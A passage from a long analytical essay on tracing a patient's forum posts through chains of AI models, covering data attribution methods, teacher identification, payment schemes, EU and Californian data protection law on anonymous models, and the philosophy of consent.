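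If Ana's effect were a thousandth of the typical variation between runs, the company would need about eight million runs with her posts and eight million without them to reduce the standard error to half the effect. Using the same random choices in both versions, as in the LoRIF paper, can lower that number considerably.

If the random choices are fixed, the comparison measures the effect of Ana's posts on the particular Model A that the company released. Averaging over many runs instead measures the effect her posts tend to have on models trained this way. The average seems fairer for payment, since otherwise her share could depend on the order in which a computer happened to shuffle the data. But the average can miss some of her influence. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) found that some training examples greatly change the spread of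 results across runs without necessarily changing the average.

Attribution methods also become less accurate when many documents repeat the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. One attribution method, TRAK, found the right document about 90 per cent of the time when a single document stated each fact, but found fewer than 10 per cent of the right documents when 50 differently worded ones stated it. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent.

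Yu and colleagues trace much of this failure to the way the methods calculate scores. Only a few words in a document carry the fact, so averaging over the whole text dilutes their scores. When they changed the calculation and counted only the highest-scoring words, the share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. Better methods may therefore find everyone who said something. They would not increase each person's leave-one-out influence, because the model would still learn the fact from the other 49 documents if one were removed.

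Searching for similar text cannot replace measuring influence. On a model with seven billion parameters, the LoRIF paper compared LoGRA, the rival method, with a method that finds training examples whose internal representations resemble the query's. An AI judge rated the similarity method's examples as more relevant, but one further training step on them raised the probability of the answer only about a quarter as much as a step on LoGRA's examples. In one case, LoRIF and LoGRA traced answers about verbal abuse and consumer protection to the same training example, a piece of offensive fiction that an assistant had written after adding a disclaimer.

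*From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) separates three properties that are easy to confuse. Provenance is where training data came from. Behavioural influence is what changes when a developer removes the data and retrains the model. Stability is whether an attribution method gives similar rankings when repeated. The researchers used a program to generate 5,000 artificial prediction tasks and recorded how it made each one. They trained a small model on these tasks and tested it on 22 real datasets.

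Removing the 5 per cent of tasks that an influence function ranked highest lowered the model's average AUC score by 0.013, compared with 0.002 (standard deviation 0.004) for a random 5 per cent. The highest-ranked tasks therefore mattered more than most, although the effect was small.

Some of the tasks contained a planted shortcut, a feature that misleadingly seems to predict the answer. The methods ranked differently when the researchers traced the model's behaviour on these shortcuts to its source. A method called TracIn was better at identifying shortcut tasks, with 1.81 times as many among its top choices as expected by chance, compared with 1.60 times for the influence function. But removing the shortcut tasks that the influence function ranked highest did 0.030 more damage than removing random shortcut tasks, compared with 0.023 for TracIn's choices.

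The influence function's rankings of individual tasks correlated at 0.85 between repetitions, and its rankings of task types correlated at 0.91. The other three methods' rankings were also more stable for task types than for individual tasks.

A perfect record that Ana's posts went into Model A, and that Model A generated Model B's training text, would establish provenance but not whether Model B would have behaved differently without her posts. Bouadi and colleagues used tasks from a program rather than from a model trained on people's data, so their experiment covers only the last step of a chain like Ana's.

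### Identifying the teacher

If the developer of Model D does not reveal which model it learned from, Ana may not know that there is a chain. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that can identify a student's teacher from text alone. It needs a list of candidate teachers and the answers that the student and each candidate give to the same prompts.

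SCOUT replaces every word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and counts sequences of three to five of these labels. It builds a profile of each candidate from the average counts and drops the 15 per cent of patterns that distinguish the candidates least. It then measures how far the student's answers are from each profile. Some candidates write much like the others, so SCOUT adjusts each distance for how close the other candidates are to that profile. The candidate with the lowest adjusted distance is the presumed teacher. If the runner-up is almost as close, SCOUT can return no verdict.

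The researchers tested SCOUT on twelve public models that descend from distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Various groups had trained these models further, which might have hidden the signs of distillation. SCOUT picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all twelve models, with each of four sets of prompts. In a separate test on newly distilled students, it identified the teacher of 18 out of 19 trained on maths and 15 out of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the list, SCOUT did not name any of the others. This clearly improves on *Who Taught You That?* (2025), which used similar patterns of grammar and beat chance but left considerable room for improvement.

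SCOUT is less accurate, however, when the candidates include closely related models. For seven models derived from DeepSeek-R1, it identified the right teacher every time from the original ten candidates. When the list also included the other six derived models, it was right for only one of the seven. A method with access to each student's version from before distillation was still right for six.

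Later training can also hide a teacher. When the researchers trained students on a second teacher's answers, SCOUT switched to the second teacher in all 36 cases by the time a quarter of that training was complete. In a repeat with 18 students, they removed the second teacher from the list at the end, and SCOUT found the first six times, the same as guessing. Jang and colleagues therefore warn that failing to detect a teacher does not prove that nobody used it.

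Even when SCOUT is correct, it identifies only Model A as the teacher, which could help Ana find out which company to ask. The method recognises Model A's grammatical patterns, which formed from the writing of a vast number of people and would be practically the same without hers. It cannot show whether her posts were in Model A's training data, let alone whether they affected what Model D learned. Linking Model A to the people whose writing trained it would require the company's training data records or a successful membership test on Model A.

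### Credit and payment

Some people hope that attribution will let AI developers pay contributors according to what their data was worth. Ana's share would probably be tiny. Suppose the developer of Model B sets aside €1 million for everyone whose text trained Model A and splits it in proportion to how much each person wrote. If Ana wrote 50,000 of Model A's trillion training tokens, she would receive five cents.

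A different rule could give her more. If one in 10,000 of Model B's paid answers concerned her illness, a developer could assign €100 to that topic. Each of the 40 members with the illness would then receive €2.50, which is 50 times as much as under the previous rule but perhaps still less than the cost of paying it. Both rules are conventions about what to reward, and neither measures influence.

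Paying people for measured influence would require amounts, but many attribution methods provide only a ranking. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude, so they had to rescale them to fit on the same graph as MAGIC's. Liu and colleagues can attribute a generated picture to training images within milliseconds, but their score is a squared difference, so it shows how strongly a training image affected the result but not whether the effect was good or bad. Some contributions may well make a model worse, and it is unclear how a payment scheme should treat the people who made them.

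Attribution is also harder when contributors say similar things. Suppose a dozen forum members described frozen fingers, and any one of their posts would have been enough to teach Model A the description. Leave-one-out gives each member zero because removing one changes nothing, even though removing all twelve would make a difference. The Shapley value seems fairer because it gives each member a twelfth of the credit. But it can reward copying. If Ana posted the same description again under a second nickname, there would be thirteen equal contributions, and her share would rise to two thirteenths.

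A proper calculation of Ana's influence on Model B would also require records that may be missing. These include Model A's training data and settings, the prompts that produced the artificial questions, the items that the filter rejected, and the details of Model B's training. Different companies may hold these records, and some may no longer exist. Even within a single model, a thorough check is seldom feasible. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) includes a comparison with full retraining, but on only four pieces of text.

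Developers could keep better records in future, as Bouadi and colleagues did for their artificial tasks. But records detailed enough for a company to pay Ana would have to connect her forum nickname to a real person with a bank account. Someone who writes about a rare illness under a nickname may not want any company to hold that information. Public credit could be worse, since it would reveal her illness to everyone.

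Group payment avoids several of these problems. A developer could pay the forum as a whole, and the members could decide whether to divide the money or spend it on something they all want, such as research into their illnesses. To estimate the forum's influence, the companies would repeat the chain without any of its posts, instead of once for each member. This would remove the posts of the dozen people who described frozen fingers all at once, so the estimate would include their shared contribution. The evidence is also somewhat better for groups. Bouadi and colleagues found rankings of types of task more stable than rankings of single tasks, and distilled image generators kept traces of a collection but not of individual pictures. Shapley values also become more practical, because ten large sources of data have only 1,024 possible combinations. Training a large model that many times would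 still be infeasible without approximations.

Pooled payment goes further and does not require measuring influence. In many European countries, makers or importers of blank media and recording devices already pay a levy for private copying, and collecting societies distribute the money to rights holders by agreed rules. A similar levy on AI developers would not require tracing influence through Model A to Model B, so it would still work if the intermediate records were gone.

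Under both approaches, people still have to decide who belongs to the group and how to divide the money. An equal split would give Ana, who wrote for years, the same amount as someone who posted once, and a split by length would reward long posts. Paying the forum also requires knowing that the company used its posts for Model A, which the company might not disclose. A group organised well enough to negotiate a payment might also be able to refuse together, as the section on aggregate statistics discusses. Under a pooled scheme, Ana could be paid even if her posts had made no difference to any model, because her claim would rest on belonging to a group whose writing developers had used.

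## Personal data: when a model or a statistic is still about someone

Ana's rights under data protection law to object and to demand erasure cover only personal data, so she has a claim over Models B, C and D only if they, or the material their developers used, still contain information about her. The influence of her posts on a model, however great, does not by itself give her any rights over it under that law. A model that her posts barely influenced may still be covered if it reveals a single fact about her.

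Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to a person and someone can identify that person. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* explain both conditions and apply them to statistics, synthetic data and AI models. The EDPB adopted the guidelines as a draft on 7 July 2026 and took public comments until 30 October. It had not published a final version by early December, so the details may still change.

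### Information that relates to a person

Under the draft, information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. The content of a medical record describes a patient, and Ana's posts describe her. Purpose matters when the information is mainly about something else but somebody uses it to evaluate or influence a person, as when a tax office uses a house's value to work out what the owner owes. The EDPB's example of effect is location data that a taxi firm collects to plan routes but that also shows when a driver takes a break. A link through effect requires a concrete possibility that someone will treat the person differently from others as a result.

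Ana's insurer uses Model D to answer letters, so she might argue that the model relates to her through its effect. That argument would probably fail if the model handles her letter like any other customer's. The insurer processes her personal data when it pastes her letter into the model, but that data comes from the letter and gives her no claim over the model itself.

A figure about a group can relate to one of its members if someone can use it to work out information about that member. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them form a team costing €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Someone could do the same subtraction with the forum's table if the forum had published one version just before Ana joined and another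 just after.

### Whether anyone can identify the person

In the EDPB's account, identifying someone means distinguishing them from other people in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. If many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both, that combination identifies them.

A rare illness makes this much easier. Suppose half of the 40 members with Ana's illness are women, a fifth are in their thirties and a tenth live in her region. If these traits are independent, the expected number of other members who match her on all three is 39 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or about 0.4.

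The law counts only means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, a means does not count if the chance of identification is insignificant in practice because identifying someone would be impossible, illegal or require disproportionate time, cost and labour. The EDPB reads these exceptions narrowly. A legal ban does not exclude a means if there is good evidence that the people concerned would ignore the ban. A contractual ban carries less weight, so Model B would not become anonymous just because its terms of use forbade users to look for real patients. The board also cautions against assuming that nobody would bother to try, and it expects AI agents to make identification quicker and cheaper.

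The people who might identify Ana include friends, neighbours, investigative journalists and criminals. Anyone can query a public model, including a former colleague who knows when she fell ill. A model that only one hospital's staff can use exposes her to fewer people. Genetic data matters for many rare illnesses, and Chatzitheodorou (2026) notes in *It's all 'relative'* that somebody may use relatives' genetic information to identify a patient even if a company refuses to share a genetic dataset with those relatives.

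### Personal for one holder and anonymous for another

In September 2025, the CJEU ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on whose means of identifying a person count. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) traces the dispute to the 2017 collapse of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors while deciding whether they should receive compensation. It then passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. eucrim's *Case C-413/23 P* reports that the SRB had not told the commenters it would do this. The SRB could match the codes to names, but Deloitte could not.

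The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle data, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform people. A lower court annulled that finding in 2023, but the CJEU later set aside that court's judgment. The case arose under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the CJEU held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they contained those people's personal opinions. Ana's views on a drug or a hospital would relate to her for the same reason. The court also confirmed that identifiability depends on context, so the same coded comments could be personal data for the SRB and anonymous for Deloitte.

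This did not excuse the SRB's failure to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments. When a controller collects data from people, it must tell them who will receive it. The court therefore assessed that duty from the SRB's position at the time of collection, regardless of what Deloitte could do with the comments.

Suppose the forum replaced nicknames with codes and sent its posts to a laboratory that could not trace them to anyone. The laboratory might hold anonymous data, but the forum would still have had to tell Ana about the laboratory when collecting her posts. The ruling probably helps her less against the company that trained Model A, because that company copied the posts from the web. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, a company that scrapes data may not have to inform people individually if this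 is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. When the company gives Model A's invented questions to Model B's developer, it passes on new text rather than Ana's comments under a code, so it would have to tell her about that developer only if the new text still related to her.

The EDPB also takes the judgment to mean that data becomes personal even for a holder who cannot identify people from it, if the holder is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who may be able to. A developer who could not find Ana in Model B might therefore still be handling her personal data if it plans to release the model to people who could.

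### Anonymising is itself a use of the data

Anonymising personal data is itself a form of processing, so the EDPB requires a legal ground for it and, for health data, also one of the conditions in Article 9. If the anonymisation is part of the same activity as the earlier processing and serves the same purpose, the controller can presume that the same ground and condition cover it.

The forum needs such a ground to count how many members report numb hands. If it compiles the table to help members compare symptoms, its ground for hosting their posts may also cover the count. If it compiles the table to sell to Model C's developer, that is a different purpose, which it would have to justify separately. Ana's consent could therefore matter when the forum counts, even if Model C contains nothing about her. The same applies to the company that generates questions with Model A, if Model A still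 contains personal data.

The controller must also tell people clearly that it will use their data to produce anonymous data, to which the GDPR no longer applies. Immediate anonymisation and deletion of the originals count in the controller's favour when it relies on legitimate interest. In the web scraping draft, the EDPB suggests that developers consider using synthetic data instead of personal data, or replacing some or all of the real data with it after collection. Following this advice may protect Ana's privacy better, but it may also mean that her rights don't apply to the resulting model.

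### What someone could infer about Ana

The anonymisation draft has three criteria. No Record Isolation means the data contains no unique combination of values relating to one person. No Linkage means nobody can match its records with other data about the same person. No Inference means nobody can use the data to reach a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual. Data that meets all three is anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. A trained model usually has no separate records to isolate or match, so whether it is anonymous tends to depend on No Inference.

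An inference is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be able to affect that person's rights and interests. It must rely on the data being tested, and it must be something nobody could have inferred from general knowledge or from facts about the population.

Someone might infer from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that a man called Connor likes green. That inference is personal data about Connor, but the statement itself is not, because it is about people in general and would support the same guess about anybody.

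In an example from the EDPB, a bank finds from its old loan records that people with a certain combination of attributes often fail to repay. It then concludes that lending to a new applicant with those attributes is risky, although the applicant was never in the records. The bank may refuse the loan, but the old records do not become information about the applicant.

Suppose Ana's insurer knows about her illness and learns from Model C that about a third of patients with it have numb hands. If the insurer writes in her file that she may have numb hands, that note is personal data, and she has rights over it against the insurer. But the note does not show that Model C is about her.

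### Comparing the data with and without her

Ideally, a developer would trace how an inference arises. Neural networks seldom allow this, so paragraph 71(b) of the draft offers a comparison instead, which footnote 43 sets out for a man called John Smith. With Ana in his place, and with everything from the forum to Model B as the procedure, it works like this:

1. Let F be the forum's posts and g the procedure that turns them into the thing under test. Here g includes training Model A, generating and filtering the questions, and training Model B. The result is g(F).
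2. Make a copy of the posts, F′, without any data that relates to Ana.
3. Run the same procedure on the copy to get g(F′).
4. Choose a property of Ana, such as how long she waited for a diagnosis. Try to infer it from g(F) and from g(F′), with the same background information each time.
5. If the inference works equally well in both cases, it comes from what is known about people like her. If it works only with g(F), it relies on her records, and g(F) relates to her.

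Someone using the forum's table to guess whether Ana has numb hands would put the chance at 13 in 40 (32.5 per cent) with her records included and 12 in 39 (30.8 per cent) without them. Her records barely change the guess, so on this point the table is not about her.

Suppose that a former colleague of Ana's gives Model B Ana's age, region and illness and asks how long such a patient waited for a diagnosis. Ana waited nine years. If Model B gives that answer in 60 of 100 attempts, and the version without her data gives it in 2 of 100, the inference relies on her records. Model B would then very probably contain personal data about Ana, since her colleague knows who she is and could act on the answer.

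This is a leave-one-out comparison, like the measure of influence in the section on attribution, but it covers only what someone can infer about Ana. Suppose she was the only member to report that a certain drug made her hands worse, and every patient now gets a warning about that drug from Model B. Her influence on the model is considerable, but it gives her no rights over Model B if nobody can identify her from the warning. The copy without her data must leave out her own posts and also other members' posts that relate to her, such as the reply "Nine years is a terrible wait, Ana."

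This kind of comparison can understate what a group's data reveals about each member. In another of the EDPB's examples, a manager sees that the whole team answered a survey and that nobody gave the company culture more than 3 out of 5. The manager now knows that every member is critical, and the EDPB treats the result as relating to each of them. Yet if one person's answer were missing, the manager would see the same low scores from everyone else and would probably guess much the same about that person, so including the answer only makes a good guess certain. For cases like this, the draft's test is whether the data produces a significantly different belief that somebody might act on, but the draft gives no figure for "significantly".

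For Model B, making the comparison is as hard as measuring Ana's influence, and it requires the forum's posts. If the originals no longer exist, the draft lets a controller argue instead that someone could have reached the same inference from general knowledge. Others can rebut that argument, but Ana would struggle to find the evidence once the company had deleted its copy of the forum.

Differential privacy limits the difference between g(F) and g(F′) in advance. If the company trained Model A with a strong guarantee covering all of one person's data together, the same limit would apply to Models B and D, because their developers worked only with what Model A produced. A guarantee covering one post at a time would protect her less, because she wrote many posts.

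### Models B, C and D under the draft

Paragraph 82 of the draft groups AI models and synthetic data with aggregate statistics, as material that represents correlations in the original data. Someone can prompt a model with facts about a person to obtain new facts about that person. If the result is specific and meaningful, the model fails the No Inference criterion.

The result must also be reliable enough for someone to act on. The EDPB gives the example of a technique that estimates the salaries of everyone in a large organisation but is right about only one employee, and nobody can tell which one. It does not regard that technique as effective. This helps Model B's developer, because a stranger who found Ana's real history among thousands of invented ones would have no particular reason to believe it. But her former colleague, who already knows half of the history, could recognise it and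 learn the rest.

The draft also lists membership inference, such as working out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that a person called Alex belongs to a rowing club. Membership inference tests on distilled language models usually found signals that are probably too weak to identify most people.

A dataset counts as anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. Otherwise, the holder must treat the whole dataset as containing personal data, unless it handles the anonymous part separately. Developers can't readily separate a model's weights in this way, so an entire model could fall under the GDPR because one patient with an unusual history might be identified from it.

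Model C is the most likely of the three to be anonymous, if each row in the table covers enough people and nobody can compare successive versions. Model D is probably anonymous too, if Model A's answers about blood tests and insurers were general. A hidden trait that passed from Model A to Model D would not identify anyone by itself. Model B is much harder to classify, because Model A wrote about patients with Ana's illness and could have repeated details of her case. Model B's developer would need to test for this, because the absence of her nickname from the artificial questions would be very weak evidence that those details were left out.

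### When an AI model counts as anonymous

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concerns only models trained on personal data, such as Model A. It covers Model B only if the invented questions still contain personal data, so an assessment of Model B has to start with those questions.

The board adopted the opinion after the Irish data protection authority asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. It concluded that such a model is not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if the parameters look nothing like the original text. Some models cannot be anonymous, such as one that a developer has fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

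Other models need individual assessment. For each person in the training data, the likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities should consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can access.

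The company must support its claim with evidence. An authority can examine how the company chose and filtered its sources, whether it used differential privacy, and how well the model withstood attempts to determine whether a particular person's data was used in training or to reconstruct the training data. A model that withstands known attacks may still be vulnerable to others. If the company's documents do not show that its measures were effective, the authority may find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has ever extracted a record from the model.

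The EDPB's opinion and its later draft are not fully consistent. In the opinion, the EDPB refers to extracting personal data that may be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically, but in the draft it asks whether a technique gives results accurate enough to distinguish someone. Suppose Model A generates a false statement that Ana drinks heavily. The statement is personal data about her and could harm her, but it is unclear whether the ability to generate it would make the model itself personal data.

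### Models built on unlawfully processed data

Suppose the company had no legal ground for copying the forum. The opinion sets out three scenarios:

- **The company uses Model A, which still contains personal data.** If an authority orders it to delete the unlawfully processed data, it cannot go on using that data in the model. In other respects, the effect on later use depends on the circumstances. If the company relies on legitimate interest for that use, the unlawful start is a factor in the weighing of interests.
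- **A hospital uses Model A, which still contains personal data.** The hospital must check for itself whether the company developed the model lawfully. It should look at where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found an infringement. The riskier its use of the model is for the people in the training data, the more thorough the check should be.
- **The company makes Model A anonymous before anyone uses it.** If running the model then involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply and the unlawful start should not affect its use. Patients may later type personal data into the model. The GDPR covers that data, but the unlawful training does not make it unlawful to process.

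The hospital's position is common. In *GDPR preconditions for generative AI* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority (AP) wrote that the vast majority of generative AI models fell short on legitimacy. It thought it plausible that the foundation models beneath them contained sensitive data that developers had collected unlawfully, but it considered continuing to use these models "not inherently unlawful".

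Anonymisation can therefore let a company keep using a model trained on unlawfully obtained data. The company could copy a patient forum without permission, train a model on it, remove everything that identifies anyone and keep a valuable product. Derived models make this simpler, because the company could use Model A to write anonymous training text, train Model B on that text and then delete Model A without ever anonymising it. Data about Ana's illness would have helped to build a commercial product, and she would have no rights over the result.

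The reply is that the first step can still be punished. The EDPB confirms in its opinion that authorities can still act against the original training and the anonymisation. They can fine the company, order it to erase data or, in serious cases, order it to erase the model. The 2026 draft supports this reply by requiring a separate legal ground for anonymisation and for generating synthetic text from a model that contains personal data. A defender can add that data protection exists to protect people from what others do with information about them, so if Model B contains no such information, restricting it would not make Ana safer.

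This reply is convincing about privacy but weaker about deterrence. An authority has to discover the breach, perhaps years later and after the company has deleted the evidence. Model B's developer may be a separate firm that did nothing unlawful and keeps the benefit even if the company is punished. It is also unclear how an order to erase a model would fit with the EDPB's view that unlawful processing at the start should not affect the later use of an anonymous model. National law may be stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian rule that nobody may use data processed in breach of data protection law, but does not discuss whether the rule would cover a model that no longer contains the data.

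### The dispute over the relative approach

The title of Chiara (2025), *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, presents *EDPS v SRB* as an endorsement of the relative approach. Supporters of that approach want to write it into the GDPR's definition of personal data. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, argues that this would make the law more workable. If data were personal for everyone as soon as anyone could identify the people in it, a laboratory with coded records and no key would owe duties to patients it could not find. It might even have to learn who they were to answer their requests. Organisations would also have less reason to remove identities before sharing data.

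Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, is among the sharpest critics of such a change. In *When data relate to us*, he and Domínguez de Olazábal welcome the *EDPS v SRB* judgment but object to a definition of personal data that depends on each company's technical ability to identify people. A company could then call data non-personal just by claiming that it cannot identify anyone. They argue that data should stay protected whoever holds it.

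Korff published a paper in October 2026 on training AI models with personal and "supposedly anonymised" data. According to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), he argues that the GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it, already strictly limits automated decisions by AI. He says changing the definition would fundamentally undermine data protection and conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He welcomes the withdrawal of the proposed change but warns that attempts to revive it continue.

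The change was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments discussed in the section on opting out. ICLE says that the new definition reflects the CJEU's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, while EDPB and EDPS (2026) say that it departs from the court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. In June 2026, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the member states were about to deliver less reform than the European Commission had proposed. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they agreed in October to keep the existing definition.

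Much of the disagreement concerns people who receive the data later. Under the EDPB's draft, the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another, but each holder must consider who is likely to receive it next. That seems the better rule for AI models, which developers routinely release to strangers. But it makes Ana's rights against a developer depend on what that developer and its likely recipients could find out, which is hard for her to know.

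### California's rule

California's Assembly Bill 1008, which took effect in January 2025, amended the definition of personal information in the California Consumer Privacy Act. The Act now states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output personal information. If Ana lived in California and Model B could produce her medical history, its developer could not argue that the model holds no personal information because it consists only of numbers.

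California's wording focuses on a model's output. Under the EDPB's approach, a model may also fail to qualify as anonymous because someone can extract data from its weights or detect that Ana's posts were in the training set. A model that never reveals a detail about her but allows that detection might therefore count as personal data in Europe but not in California.

The Californian act also excludes aggregate consumer information, which would probably include the forum's table, and information that a business reasonably believes the person has lawfully made available to the general public. Ana posted on a public forum, so she might have no claim even over Model A, which was trained directly on her posts. The GDPR has no general exception of this kind, so in Europe her public posts remain personal data.

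## Consent: whether permission extends to what is derived from a person's data

Data protection law gives Ana no say over a model that contains nothing about her. She may still feel that someone should have asked her permission before building it. Whether she is right depends partly on what her agreement would have changed.

### What consent does

In the philosophy of rights, Ana has a claim that a company leave her posts alone if and only if the company has a duty to her to do so (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Ceasing To Have a Right*, a chapter of Thomson's *The Realm of Rights* (1990), describes consent as a way of ending such a claim. A woman who agrees to let a friend eat her salad no longer has a claim against his eating it. He gains what Thomson calls a privilege, which means he has no duty to her not to eat it.

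A person's consent waives only their own claims. If Ana retold another member's story in a post, her consent would not waive that member's claims.

Consent can also give someone the power to pass a thing on to others. If the woman tells her friend he can do what he likes with the salad, he may give it to somebody else. Similarly, if Ana told the company it could do what it liked with her posts, it could license them to other developers, who would not have to ask her again. She could instead let the company train Model A on her posts without letting it license them.

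A lack of information doesn't always invalidate consent. On Thomson's account, someone who consents while knowing too little, or with too few acceptable alternatives, still gives a privilege unless the person receiving it is at fault for the lack of information or alternatives. A company that lied to Ana about its plans would therefore gain no privilege from her agreement, but her agreement would stand if nobody could have known what Model A would later write.

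Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill also treat consent as a waiver in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). According to a review of the book, *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), they hold that a surgeon needs consent because cutting someone open would otherwise breach an obligation. The standard for consent should therefore vary with the obligation, so checking a pulse requires less than heart surgery. They think the usual demand for ever fuller disclosure sets a standard doctors and researchers can't meet.

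Manson and O'Neill care less about whether information is private or public than about what people do with it. Even though Ana's posts were public, she may have a claim against a company that copies them all to build a product, but not against another patient who reads them.

### How far one permission reaches

*The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty 2021) defines the scope of consent as the range of actions that a person permits by consenting. The question of whether Ana's consent extends to Model B is therefore too vague, because making Model B took several actions, from copying the forum to training on Model A's text, and her consent could cover only some of them.

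Suppose that when she joined the forum, she had ticked a box that read "AI developers may use my posts to build tools for patients," thinking of a symptom checker. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, sets out three ways to decide what she permitted. The first counts whatever she intended to permit, and the second counts only what she both intended and communicated. Dougherty rejects both and defends the third, on which what she permitted depends on how the evidence supports interpreting her behaviour.

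To illustrate the difference, Woodard describes the owner of a summer house who tells a friend to bring her dog. The owner thinks the dog is a golden retriever, but it is a Labrador. The permission seems to cover the Labrador, even if the owner privately wanted no Labradors. By the same reasoning, Ana could not exclude Model B just because she had pictured something else when she ticked the box.

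Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes Dougherty's full principle. An act falls within the scope of a person's consent at a given time if and only if:

- the person has consented and has not revoked the consent;
- the available reliable evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that the person intended the consent to apply to that act;
- the evidence that the other party would have after making all the enquiries it ought to make also sufficiently supports that interpretation.

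How much evidence is enough depends partly on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. The wording of Ana's box gives good support for training Model A, fair support for having it write practice questions for a patients' tool like Model B, and little support for selling Model A to an insurer. Since the posts concern people's health, the company should probably have asked the forum before selling the model.

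Ichikawa objects that Dougherty turns a duty to check into part of consent. In his example, a neighbour asks to use his garden, and he says yes just as a passing train drowns out his words. Ichikawa thinks he has consented and the neighbour has a separate duty to make sure. On Dougherty's principle, the neighbour does not yet have consent. If Ana meant her box to cover Model B but the wording left that unclear, and the company never checked, Dougherty would say the company acted without her consent, while Ichikawa would say it had her consent but was careless.

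Woodard objects that the principle gives too little guidance, because it requires people to weigh conventions, context, past dealings and personality, and they will disagree about what counts. This is a serious problem for AI training, where a company can't study the history and preferences of a million contributors and has to rely almost entirely on the wording they all saw.

Biobanks, which store tissue and health records for research, have faced the same difficulty for decades. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* distinguishes blanket consent, which allows any future use of a sample, from broad consent, which allows future uses within limits such as oversight by an ethics board. Critics say donors can't make an informed decision if they don't know the specific uses. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes broad consent as consent to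 governance, because donors agree to let a committee, which should include some donors, decide about particular projects. Caulfield and Murdoch (2017), in *Genes, cells, and biobanks*, found continuing disagreement about how much control donors keep.

AI models make old permissions harder to interpret. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) discusses models trained on recordings of brain activity, which can come from decades of public datasets collected for different purposes. The datasets' terms range from bans on identifying participants to open-ended phrases such as "agree for future research on health and disease". A volunteer who agreed to that phrase years ago may have permitted a model that diagnoses epilepsy, but it is much less clear that they permitted a commercial product trained on that model's outputs.

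### The argument that Model B needs Ana's permission

In the main version of the case, there was no box, and the company trained Model A without asking anyone. Ana could argue as follows:

1. Training Model A on her posts without her permission wronged her.
2. Anyone who makes something that depends on a wrong needs the victim's permission.
3. Model B depends on the training of Model A.
4. Therefore, Model B's developer needs her permission.

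She published the posts for other patients to read, which is not the same as agreeing to every use of them. Their being public is still the obvious objection to the first premise, since people learn from public writing all the time without asking the writer, and the GDPR lets companies process some data without consent. But the EDPB says in its web scraping draft that people who put their data on a page open to everyone have not thereby consented to scraping for a specific purpose. The absence of a robots.txt file, which asks automated collectors to stay away, does not count as consent either.

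Still, training without permission doesn't always wrong people. The EDPB contrasts a platform that allows scraping and warns its users about it with one that blocks scrapers and promises that nobody may use its users' data for AI. Only users of the first platform can reasonably expect AI developers to collect their data. The first premise is therefore doubtful if Ana's forum allowed scraping and warned its users, but strong if it blocked scrapers and made that promise.

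The second premise is too broad. Suppose a doctor learns from a stolen letter that a common drug can cause blindness. She should not have read the letter, but neither she nor a colleague who hears the warning from her needs the writer's permission to warn patients. A narrower premise is more plausible: people who wrong someone should not keep the gains without making amends, and anyone who knowingly takes part shares that duty. On this version, Ana gets no veto over Model B, but the company owes her something, perhaps money or an apology. Model B's developer owes her something too if it ordered the artificial questions knowing how the company had trained Model A.

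A critic of the third premise can say that Model B depends on Model A but hardly at all on Ana's posts. Model B would probably be much the same if the company had left her out, so it does not depend on the wrong done to her. But one could dismiss every contributor in the same way, even though Model B would not exist without their combined writing.

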